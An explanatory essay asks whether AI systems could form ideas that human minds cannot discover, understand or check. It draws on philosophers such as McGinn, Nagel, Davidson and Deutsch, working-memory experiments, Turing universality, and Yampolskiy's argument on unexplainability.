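# Could AI think thoughts that humans cannot, and could people resist the harmful ones?

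## What would it mean for a thought to be beyond human biology?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, the American mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) wrote, "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think." Dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people miss, he noted, and people cannot see some wavelengths of light. It should not be surprising, he suggested, if the wiring of human brains also prevents some thoughts. The limits of human understanding are an old subject of debate, but artificial intelligence has given it a practical side, because a machine that reasons need not share the limits of a brain.

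Hamming suggested that evolution "may possibly have blocked us" from thinking in some directions while asking how far evolution could explain why mathematics works so well in science. He named no blocked thought and gave no method for finding one. His evidence was that people think well about things of roughly their own size but have great trouble with the very small and the very large. He also reckoned that at most 20 generations had lived since Galileo and Newton, and at most 200 if science is 4,000 years old, which is too few for natural selection to have done much to fit brains to the subject. Brains that evolved for other purposes may well miss parts of physics, but they also produced Newton's mechanics and quantum theory, so a lack of evolutionary preparation does not by itself put a subject out of reach.

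### Hearing and thinking

The comparison with hearing is weaker than it looks, because people can think about things they cannot sense. An ear responds only to a fixed band of frequencies, but a person who has never heard ultrasound can still state its frequency, work out how it will echo and build a scanner that uses it. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) lists ultraviolet light, X-rays and gravitational waves among the many things that unaided senses miss and that instruments turn into a form people can perceive.

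*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) takes the separation to its extreme by imagining a "pure thinker", a mind with no senses. Its thoughts would be limited, but it could plausibly think that it exists, use general concepts such as "object" and "part", and even suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. Hamming's analogy therefore supports only the modest point that the brain, like the ear, is an organ with a particular structure. The analogy doesn't show whether that structure prevents people from grasping any truths.

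The analogy makes the problem look easier than it is, because people can watch a dog react to a whistle they can't hear, while a missing thought may leave no such sign. Hamming retells a parable of the astronomer Arthur Eddington in which men fish the sea with a net, examine the catch and conclude that fish have a minimum size. People who lacked a concept could likewise mistake a limit of their own minds for a fact about the world, as the fishermen did with their net. A machine might provide the missing sign if it kept succeeding for reasons nobody could follow.

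A thought here means either a claim that can be true or false, such as "17 is a prime number", or a concept used in one, such as "prime". Concepts matter more than single claims because an animal or person who lacks a concept misses every truth that involves it. Boudry and colleagues give prime numbers as an example of what dogs and pigs will never understand. An animal without that concept can't even wonder whether 17 is prime, whereas a pupil who gets the answer wrong can.

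This definition excludes what experiences feel like. A bat may have sensations that no human will ever share, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel has suggested that some facts about one creature's point of view cannot be represented from any other. But if such sensations were enough, any animal with an unfamiliar sense would have thoughts beyond human biology, and the question would be trivial. The definition also leaves open whether a machine is conscious. Slides for Hamming's course *Learning to Learn* (2003) suggest that thinking may be "the way something is done" rather than what is done, in which case a machine might reach a true conclusion without thinking. The definition used here depends on the conclusion and whether a human mind could grasp it.

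### Discovery, understanding and checking

"Humans cannot think it" may mean that people would never have come up with the idea, that they could not grasp it if somebody told them, or that they could not find out whether it is true.

An idea is beyond unaided discovery when humans would not have reached it by themselves but can understand it once it is explained. A card trick is a small example. A spectator may watch the trick fifty times without guessing the method, then understand it completely after a ten-second explanation.

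An idea is beyond human understanding when no human could grasp it, even with the best teaching and any notes or tools available. Nobody can give an example of such an idea, so the illustrations come from animals. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food began as rock, and better teaching would not help.

A claim is beyond checking when humans could not establish whether it is true, even with tools they trust. One example is the claim that an even number of raindrops fell on Rome in the year Julius Caesar died. A child could think of this claim and understand it, but no one can check it because the evidence is gone.

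The card trick shows that the weakest claim does not imply the others. A spectator who would never have found the method can still understand it, and can check it by dealing the cards. So when a machine produces an idea that no expert had thought of, this shows at most that people could not have found the idea unaided. Evidence for any stronger claim has to come from serious but failed attempts to explain the idea to people.

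Some claims are uncheckable for reasons unrelated to human brains. A computer couldn't check the claim about the raindrops either. Hamming mentions Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. This limit applies to a machine's formal system as much as to a mathematician's. The claims that matter here are those that a machine could settle and people could not.

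"Understanding" is ambiguous too. Boudry and colleagues distinguish representing something accurately from grasping that representation intuitively. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can derive its properties. For example, it has 16 corners because each corner is a choice between two values in each of four dimensions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). But they cannot picture it the way anyone can picture a cube. It would still be odd to call the tesseract beyond understanding, since a student can learn why it has 16 corners and use the same reasoning for five dimensions.

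A harder case would be a theory that gave the right answers while nobody could see why. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that people might be able to represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it. People could then write the theory down and use it, but still be unable to understand it.

### Limits of the brain and limits of circumstance

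A thought is beyond human biology if the brain itself prevents people from having it, rather than a lack of schooling, time or the right culture. The philosopher Colin McGinn uses the term "cognitive closure" for the condition of a mind whose built-in make-up prevents it from forming certain concepts or theories. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, illustrates the difference with heredity. Before Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA, nobody could explain how traits pass from parents to children. Biologists' instruments and chemistry changed in the years before the discovery, but their brains did not, so heredity was an unsolved problem rather than a case of cognitive closure.

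The limit is also physical rather than logical, as Vlerick points out. The thought itself need not be contradictory or supernatural, and a creature with a different brain might find it easy. A rough test is whether any human could reach the thought in a different setting, such as another century or with other teachers and colleagues. If someone could, biology is not the obstacle. By this test, one person's failure to learn calculus is not evidence of a limit on the species, and neither is a society's lack of a word for zero.

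Time limits are harder to classify. The length of a human life is a biological fact, and so is the small number of items a person can hold in mind at once. No individual could finish an argument that took three hundred years to read. A series of readers who left each other good notes might get through it, but it is less clear whether anyone at the end would understand the whole argument.

The example of the notes raises the question of whether the aids a thinker uses count as part of the thinker. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. Boudry and colleagues distinguish bare brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have the help of writing, mathematics, computers and other people, and they observe that no scientist could model the planet's climate with a bare brain. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a dispute among philosophers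 over whether such aids are literally parts of the mind. Defenders of the "extended mind" hold that some of them are, and defenders of "embedded cognition" reject this.

Avoiding a badly drawn line matters more here than settling the dispute. If only the bare brain counts, much of modern science is already beyond human biology, and the claim is true but uninteresting. If everything a person uses counts, an AI system does too, and no machine could have a thought beyond the human who operates it. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) leans toward the second view, treating it as basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

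A more useful rule allows paper, calculators and colleagues, as long as some person or group ends up able to follow the reasons. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community does. Somebody can explain each part. If nobody could explain one part, and the only evidence for it was a machine's output, the community would have the result without understanding it.

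Wolpert (2022) has less faith in these aids. He calls language perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" that humanity has developed, but also "horribly limited", and he asks whether mathematics inherits its limits, since people ultimately formulate mathematics in language. He leaves the question open, but it is a fair one, because the tools' long record of success covers only problems that people were able to pose.

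### Faster minds and better minds

The question is pressing mostly because of large language models. Developers first train these AI systems on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer, reason and act. The software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. Many layers of arithmetic then adjust each list based on the lists before it, so that the numbers for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

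Training adjusts the numerical settings behind this arithmetic, often many billions of them, to improve the model's predictions. Developers do not decide what the lists in the middle layers will stand for. When a pattern of activity there tracks some feature of the world and affects what the model does next, researchers call it an internal representation. Training does not guarantee that every such pattern has a counterpart in human vocabulary. People read the model's output, which is in human words, so a model could in principle carry a distinction that its text never expresses.

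The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished between a system that would think differently from people and one that would only think more. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and need not be better or faster at the things humans already do. *Quality superintelligence*, an online reference entry by Pablo and Leo, defines it a little differently, as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom illustrates quality superintelligence with the gap between humans and other animals.

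According to the summary, digital components are ten million times faster than neurons. A mind that ran faster by the same factor would do about 27,000 years of human thinking in a day. In practice, people could not discover much of what it found without help, but each step would be one that a person could take, and a good explanation is often far shorter than the search that led to it. A quality superintelligence might have ideas that no explanation could make people understand, though the physicist David Deutsch denies that this is possible. He argues that humans can understand anything that can be explained. Speed and quality superintelligence could also each eventually lead to the other, according to the summary, presumably because a fast enough mind could design a better one.

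A result that baffles every expert could rest on a million ordinary steps or on a single concept that no human brain can form. These cases may be hard to tell apart from the outside, but patience would help only with the first.

Can machines have ideas that human brains cannot produce or understand, or do they reason as humans do, only faster and at greater length? If some of those ideas were harmful, could people recognise and resist them?

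## Is there a ceiling on what human minds can understand?

A machine could have an idea beyond human understanding only if human understanding has a limit. Philosophers who think it does usually begin with the limits of other animals. An armadillo cannot do elementary arithmetic, and a monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn (1989) uses both examples in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* to suggest that there are things humans cannot understand either.

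The argument for a ceiling has three premises. Every other species fails to grasp some truths. The human brain evolved as theirs did, so it too will suit some tasks better than others. And what exists does not depend on whether a given brain can represent it. So there are probably some truths that people cannot grasp.

The least controversial premise is that the world doesn't depend on what humans can think about, since electrons existed long before anyone could think about them. Thomas Nagel defended this premise in *The View From Nowhere* (1986), arguing that reality may have aspects that humans could never conceive. Together with the fact that brains evolved, the premise shows that a ceiling is possible. The claim that there probably is one depends on the comparison with other species, which is only as good as their resemblance to us.

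The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He argues that children can learn a language from few and messy examples because the brain's structure steers them toward certain kinds of grammar. The same structure would make other kinds very hard or impossible to learn. On this view, any mind that can learn also has limits, because a mind with no built-in leanings would learn nothing.

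In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended this to any mind. Every theory of the mind has to assume some built-in structure, because a thing with none, such as a brick, has no beliefs. Fodor found it hard to see how such a structure could allow every belief. If he is right, there are also beliefs that AI systems cannot form, though not necessarily the same ones that people cannot form.

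But a fixed structure can have a very wide range. A typewriter has a few dozen keys and can produce any English text, including books nobody has written yet. Deutsch uses a similar idea, starting from universal computation, to argue against a ceiling. Fodor's argument also doesn't show what people are missing or whether any of it matters.

### McGinn's candidate

McGinn thinks people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness, and he considers how anyone might find P.

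Introspection shows people their own experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals things laid out in space, such as cells and currents, and McGinn cannot imagine any such thing that would make the link intelligible. Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive. McGinn suggests they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of the objects they could see. But an inference from observations of the brain introduces only what is needed to explain them, and physical causes are enough. On this argument, neuroscientists will never have a reason to introduce P, the property that would explain the link, however long they continue.

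P is a property in a scientific theory, not a sensation, so it counts as a thought in the sense used here. It would also be out of reach for a reason that has little to do with brainpower. McGinn says that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped if they formed concepts the same way. Fodor, reviewing McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, described the problem as being "smart in the wrong way".

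To find P, a mind would have to think about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, somewhat as people seem to think about numbers. McGinn is not sure that such a mind is possible. He calls a question that people cannot answer "relatively" closed if some other kind of mind could answer it and "absolutely" closed if none could. A machine could answer such a question only if it is relatively closed.

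The weak point in McGinn's argument is that he considers the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers can ask people what they are experiencing while scanning their brains, and a theory would have to explain why the reports and scans correlate. McGinn could answer that a spoken report is one more physical event with a physical cause, but the people giving the reports also know the experiences they are describing. McGinn accepts that people can see a connection between things they know through different faculties, so it is unclear why a theory could not start from both sources of evidence.

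History is also a reason to be cautious about calling any mystery permanent. John Locke, the 17th-century philosopher, thought humans could never have a true science of matter because their ideas of matter depend so heavily on their senses. McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong, and that the long failure to explain consciousness is suggestive but far from conclusive.

### Animals that cannot ask

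The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the comparison with animals fails because a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, so nothing about electrons baffles it. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be baffled by them. Dennett wanted to see an example of a creature that could understand a question but never its true answer. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel separately raised a similar objection.

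The objection has some force, because language lets people combine a limited stock of words into endlessly many new sentences, including descriptions of things nobody has ever seen, and no other animal has a comparable ability. If this ability is what made arithmetic and physics possible, the failures of animals without it are weak evidence about what people can understand.

*On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016), an article in *Minds and Machines*, defends McGinn by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. It argues that Dennett and Kriegel's objection does not apply to an analogy based on the non-linguistic kind. An example of Chomsky's may illustrate non-linguistic closure. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. A rat in that maze cannot put its problem into words, but it still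 has one, because it wants the food and keeps going the wrong way.

This defence means a human ceiling is still possible, but it gives less reason to think one is likely. A rat that could talk and count might solve the maze, and people may have stopped failing in that way when they acquired language.

McGinn's own paper describes a creature closer to what Dennett asked for, with the sort of mind David Hume believed humans have, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a creature could notice that objects are solid and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it could not form the idea of an atom. The example shows that such a limit is possible in principle, though not that any real creature has it. McGinn also mentions five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but they may become able to understand it as they grow up.

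Nagel imagined a species whose adults have the minds of human nine-year-olds for life. They can talk and ask why things fall, but they will never understand general relativity. If one of them guessed that some truths were beyond the whole species, they would be right, even though they could not name an example. Nagel argued that people could be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

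The nine-year-olds are a better comparison than the armadillo because they have language. Their case makes it hard to claim that anyone who can ask a question can understand the answer. One could still hold that ordinary adults have crossed some further threshold, beyond which they can understand anything with enough teaching and the right notation, but that claim needs its own argument.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert doubts that asking questions is the most advanced form of thought possible. He observes that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no concept of a question. Something might be as far beyond questions as questions are beyond a paramecium, and people would not notice that they lacked it.

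He has a similar worry about mathematics. Everything mathematicians have written consists of finite strings of symbols, much like sentences. Such strings may be able to describe all of reality, or they may be just the kind of thing a talking animal would invent, and unable to describe most of it.

Finite strings can still express facts about infinite things. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers takes only a paragraph. Digital computers work with finite strings too, so if Wolpert is right about this limit, today's language models share it. Wolpert also recognises that he has to use human language and reasoning to ask what lies outside them. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he suggests that contact with an alien intelligence could be one way around this problem.

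### Understanding without intuition

Some problems may seem beyond human understanding only because their answers feel unsatisfying. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses an accurate account with one that feels intelligible. In their view, he wants to show that people cannot have an accurate account of how the brain produces consciousness, but his evidence is that people can't imagine an account that would satisfy them.

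Whether a theory feels intelligible is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, made intuitive sense and was wrong. In quantum theory, roughly speaking, a particle can be in two places at once. That may never feel intelligible to anyone, yet physicists use the theory's equations to describe particles accurately. Mathematicians likewise calculate with infinity, though they struggle to imagine infinite space.

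Intuition can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who pointed out that it was once just as strange to hear that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Metaphors and thought experiments help intuition change. A pupil who pictures an atom as a tiny solar system is wrong, but a teacher can correct the picture later with mathematics.

The criticism works well against McGinn's talk of mystery and miracles, but less well against his claim about inference. That claim concerns where new concepts come from and does not depend on anyone feeling puzzled. McGinn accepts that theories may refer to things nobody can perceive or picture. Vlerick and Boudry have shown that one kind of evidence for a ceiling is bad, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that humans can understand everything.

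Quantum theory is also a mild case. Physicists lack a satisfying picture of superposition, but they can explain how each prediction follows from the equations. If a machine devised a theory, people might not be able to explain even how its predictions follow.

Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine their tools for thinking in endlessly many ways. They conclude that anyone who calls a mystery permanent should have to show that no combination would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could realistically show that, since it would require knowing every future tool. Endlessly many combinations also need not cover everything. For example, starting with 2 and repeatedly adding 2 produces endlessly many numbers but never 7.

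There could also be a ceiling on which descriptions of the world humans can understand, even if no part of the world is beyond their understanding. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) discusses alien scientists whose minds are so different from ours that people can't understand their theories. He doesn't think this means people can't understand what those theories describe. Humans might describe the same things in their own way, just as a map and a list of directions can both get a traveller to the station.

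The American philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of completely alien thought makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what could justify treating a creature's sounds or marks as a language. An interpreter has to connect many of them with circumstances, for example by noticing that the creature makes a certain sound when it rains. The interpreter also has to assume that the creature is right about most such things, or there would be no way to work out what it means. This process is already translation, and Davidson argued that if none of it worked, there would be no reason to think the creature was saying anything.

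Davidson's argument is strongest against a wholly untranslatable set of concepts. He also thought that people could make sense of partial differences only against a background of agreement, but this allows for much that is hard or impossible to translate. Nagel's nine-year-olds could agree with a physicist about rain, chairs and lunch but still not understand her work.

Nagel also objected that Davidson's test ties what exists too closely to what people could recognise. The nine-year-olds might never find a reason to treat the physicist's equations as meaningful, but the equations would still be meaningful. The children might get a hint, though, if the machines she built using the equations kept working. Large language models are far from wholly alien, since they learn from human text and answer in it. The question for them is whether some of what they represent cannot be translated.

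### How much fits in the mind at once

Psychologists have measured a more ordinary limit in working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as the digits in a sum. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of working memory's central store at 3 to 5 meaningful items in young adults.

What counts as one item depends on what the person knows. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) described how people can recode information into larger "chunks". The string 101000100111 has twelve digits, too many for most people to remember after one look. Someone who has learned to read binary digits in threes can turn 101 into 5, 000 into 0, 100 into 4 and 111 into 7, and remember 5047. Each new digit carries three times as much information as an old one, because it picks out one of eight possibilities instead of one of two. The number of chunks that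 fit in memory has barely changed, but the person can now recall the whole string.

But an idea's complexity depends on more than the number of items in it. A shopping list of four items is easier to think about than an equation with four unknowns. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defined capacity by how many things a person can relate to one another at the same time. "Larger than" relates two things, and "2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6" relates four.

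Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others, because they needed problems that people could not solve piece by piece. Suppose people prefer fresh cake to frozen by 2 points for chocolate and by 5 for carrot. The difference of 3 is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If that difference is 3 for iced cakes but only 1 for plain ones, the gap of 2 is a three-way interaction among freshness, flavour and icing. Each extra variable adds another level of comparison.

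The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience with such data. They looked at bar graphs of invented results and completed sentences describing the interaction, while the researchers timed them. Each variable had two values, so the number of bars doubled with every variable added: 8 for three variables, 16 for four and 32 for five. Because more bars also mean more to read, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had 8 bars in total and about the same amount of text.

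Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a report on the study, quotes participants as saying "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track". Halford and his colleagues concluded that a person can process at most about four variables together.

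The study was small and used one unfamiliar type of problem, so the exact number may not apply to other kinds of thinking. It also measured how much people could hold in mind at once, rather than what they could work out in a month. Still, the participants interpreted data for a living, and adding one more variable left them guessing.

Pencil and paper would have changed the result. Anyone who can add and subtract can calculate a five-way interaction by adding the heights of 16 of the bars and subtracting the heights of the other 16, using a simple rule to tell which are which. A good student can also learn why the rule works, which is that it takes differences of differences until it has covered every variable. The student never holds all five variables in mind, but it would be strange to conclude that the five-way interaction is beyond human understanding.

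Forming a new concept can help even more than writing things down. Whether a solid block floats in water depends on four quantities, the mass and volume of the block and the mass and volume of a sample of the water. Dividing mass by volume gives density, which leaves only two quantities to compare. This works because mass and volume affect floating only through their ratio. Density alone doesn't determine whether a block is small and light or huge and heavy, but a person can go back to the original quantities when they matter.

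Not every relation can be shortened like this. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 (2^20) possible combinations. If the outcome for each combination is arbitrary, no concept can summarise them, and the shortest full description will be about as long as a table of all the outcomes. A machine with enough memory could store that table but would find no deeper reason for the outcomes either, so this limit on understanding is not specific to humans.

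The troubling case, between density and the arbitrary table, would be a relation whose pattern is real and compact enough for some other mind to use, but whose smallest meaningful part involves ten or twenty things at once. People could perhaps calculate with it, as they can with the five-way interaction, without finding any sequence of smaller ideas that explains why it holds. Nobody has proved that such a relation exists for humans, and the experiments on working memory cannot rule one out.

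People might also reach a ceiling without noticing. When the University of Queensland (2005) announced the results of the 2005 experiment, it warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and make the wrong decision. The participants' confidence dropped along with their accuracy, which gave them some warning. But someone who learned a ten-variable theory from a fluent teacher might come away with a three-variable version and find it perfectly clear.

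## Does universal computation mean humans can think anything a machine can?

The limits of working memory may matter less than they seem to, because people can break a long calculation into steps small enough for anyone to follow. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, worked out how small the steps can be. He compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on the square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes its state. Turing argued that these operations cover everything a person does when calculating. He justified the fixed number of states by pointing out that human memory is limited.

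One of his example machines has four states and prints 0 and 1 in turn forever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it just moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

That machine can do only one job, but its instructions are a short list of symbols. Turing showed how to write any such list as a single number, which for this machine has 47 digits. He then designed one machine that could read the instructions of any other from its tape and imitate it. At each step, the imitating machine looks up the instruction that applies and writes down what the other machine would have on its tape next. Universal computation means that one fixed machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any procedure that any computer can. A phone is slower than a supercomputer and has less memory, but with enough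 time and added memory it could carry out the same procedures.

A person can follow the universal machine's instructions too. Turing, as quoted on the site Quotewise, described someone with paper, pencil, eraser and strict discipline as "in effect a universal machine". An AI model is a program, so a patient enough person could do all the arithmetic that produces its answer. This seems to imply that humans could, in principle, think anything a machine can.

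Universality also weakens Fodor's argument that a mind's built-in structure must rule out some beliefs. A calculator that can only add can still multiply by adding repeatedly, so a multiplication key would save time but not extend what it can work out. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) argue that people are probably universal already, so in theory they have no expressive power left to gain. They also argue that in practice people have tightly limited resources, so a concept built from older ones can change what someone can think.

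Language models are universal in the same sense. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) let Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro keep adding its output to the end of its input, so the growing text served as a tape. With a suitable prompt, the model could apply 2,027 rules, enough to imitate a universal Turing machine. People and language models can therefore run the same programs. But later models solve problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro could not, even though they are no more universal, so universality is a poor measure of ability.

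### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, draws a stronger conclusion than Turing did. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022), he told Dwarkesh Patel that brains are universal hardware, so only speed and memory limit the programs they can run. He said people can increase both. If a computer thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch also rejects the idea that some thoughts need a special organ that humans lack. Such an organ would have to affect the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, and an artificial device could compute which signals to send.

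Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. This goes beyond Turing's result, because a universal computer only has to run the programs it is given, while an explainer has to create explanations or at least grasp them. Deutsch acknowledged this gap in a conversation that Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said that a universal machine could run a program for speaking any language but would not have the knowledge built in, and that the real problem is creating that knowledge.

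Deutsch's case for human understanding comes from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains. Deutsch replies that if Rees means brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means anything else, Deutsch argues, he is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch likens to believing in the supernatural.

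The second half of this reply assumes what it needs to prove. Rees suggests that a fact humans can't explain could still be explained by some other mind, which would not make the fact supernatural. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls Rees's view the more scientific one, because natural selection shaped people to reproduce rather than to understand black holes.

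Deutsch has a better argument about the burden of proof. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view, but that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should have to explain why. Mathematicians have done this by proving that some propositions are undecidable. Nobody has done it for a truth that a machine could understand and people could not. The demand is fair, but such a truth could exist even if nobody has proved that it does.

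Deutsch's view of apes also shows why hardware can't settle the matter. He guesses that someone who could rewire an ape's brain neuron by neuron could give it a fully human intellect, despite its much smaller memory. If so, apes have good enough hardware but lack the right software. A machine's software might similarly be ahead of ours. Deutsch thinks there is no level above ours, because humans acquired the ability to explain in a single jump to universality. In his book, he presents this as a guess. He allows that there could be several levels but knows of no plausible argument for them.

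Some researchers who study the inner workings of AI models hope that he is right. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", modelled on his thesis. The strong form of the principle is that people could understand everything important about how an intelligence behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. It covers only intelligences within some class of "explanatory complexity", which they leave for others to define, and they offer no argument that it is true. Turing specified his universal machine in full and showed that it worked, but nobody has done anything similar for explanation.

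### Following the steps without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to pass back sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. His critics replied that the person is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese.

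The argument from universality fails here whichever side is right, because both agree that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Searle thinks nothing in the room does, and his critics think the whole room might. If the rulebook were instead the numerical settings of an AI model that had found a new theory in physics, the person could do all the arithmetic, write out the model's answer and know no more about the theory than someone who had only read the answer.

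Einstein supposedly said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, and Deutsch uses the remark to support his case. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason further with them. Someone running a program by hand may gain nothing they can reason with. The participant adds that he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten, but he would not have known why he was doing it or been able to work out a rule he had forgotten.

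One person could not finish even the arithmetic in a lifetime. Suppose a language model does about 200 billion operations to produce each token. Someone doing one operation a second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token, and more than 120,000 years for a sentence of twenty tokens. A model of that size might have 100 billion numerical settings, which would fill 100 million pages if printed a thousand to a page.

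If all eight billion people on Earth divided the work, each doing one operation a second without having to wait for anyone else's result, they would finish a token in 25 seconds and a thousand-token answer in about seven hours. But helping with the calculation would not make any of them understand the answer better, so short lifetimes are not the main obstacle.

The 6,000-year figure also exaggerates how hard the model's idea would be to learn, because copying every operation is about the slowest way to find out what a program does. Tracing every switch in a pocket calculator as it multiplied two large numbers would be tedious, but children learn multiplication at school. The hand calculation puts a limit on how long it takes to reproduce the model's answer, but it doesn't measure how long a good teacher would need to explain it.

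Another objection in the same discussion is that a truly universal machine has unlimited memory, which no brain has. Deutsch told Pinker, a psychologist, that the computer he was speaking on was also an approximation of a universal machine, but that it behaved exactly like one as long as it did not reach its limits. Paper can extend a person's memory, but it does not remove the limit on working memory.

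Deutsch would deal with this by adding hardware to the brain. The participant who discussed Einstein's pencil accepts that gradual additions might let a future version of himself understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to him as he is now. With enough additions, the example would also no longer be about human biology.

### If everyone can explain everything, why do people differ?

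Patel told Deutsch that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch accepted that brain damage can limit what someone is able to learn, but said that if the figure is anywhere near 24%, the cause must be software. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives who had to emigrate soon spoke languages they had never expected to learn.

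Patel found it odd that people would choose to do badly on tests and take jobs that pay less, and thought lower ability was a simpler explanation. Deutsch replied that these people may in effect belong to a different culture. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn far more than the vocabulary of physics to understand a quantum computer.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that some unknown factor might be responsible, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If adults respond to something about the child's appearance, twins would get similar treatment in different homes. Patel objected that parents everywhere would have to be reacting to a trait that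 researchers had never identified. He also cited a correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ, and Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere.

Deutsch's answers are unconvincing as an account of why people differ, but his thesis doesn't depend on them. He already allows for differences in speed and memory, so he could accept that genes give some people more of both. A counterexample would be a healthy person who badly wanted to understand something that others could understand, but still could not do so with excellent teaching and unlimited time. Twin studies do not test for this. As Pinker explained in the conversation with Walker, heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences within a group, not what any one member could do.

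But nobody can test what people could learn with unlimited time, and Deutsch could always blame a failure on motivation or culture. The objections also matter in practice. If modest differences in speed and memory determine who learns quantum computing in a lifetime, the much larger differences between people and machines could prevent people from learning a great deal of what machines can.

### Stronger and weaker machines

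In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that people could not fully understand some decisions of a superintelligent AI. One of his arguments comes from the theory of automata, which ranks imaginary machines by the patterns they can recognise. For example, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory cannot always tell whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it can count only up to a fixed limit. A machine that can also keep a pile of counters can do this by adding one for each a and removing one for each b. Yampolskiy argues that humans are to superintelligence as the weaker machine is to the stronger one.

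The theorem about automata is sound, but it applies only when the strings have no maximum length. If no string has more than 1,000 a's, a machine with about 2,000 states and no pile of counters can recognise every one. Brains and computers both have finite memories, so strictly speaking they belong to the same class and differ only in size. Yampolskiy accepts that no machine will have infinite memory and that, given infinite time, people are in the same class as a superintelligence. He claims, however, that the gap is so large that the machine's memory might as well be infinite. That could well be true, but it is an estimate rather than an impossibility result.

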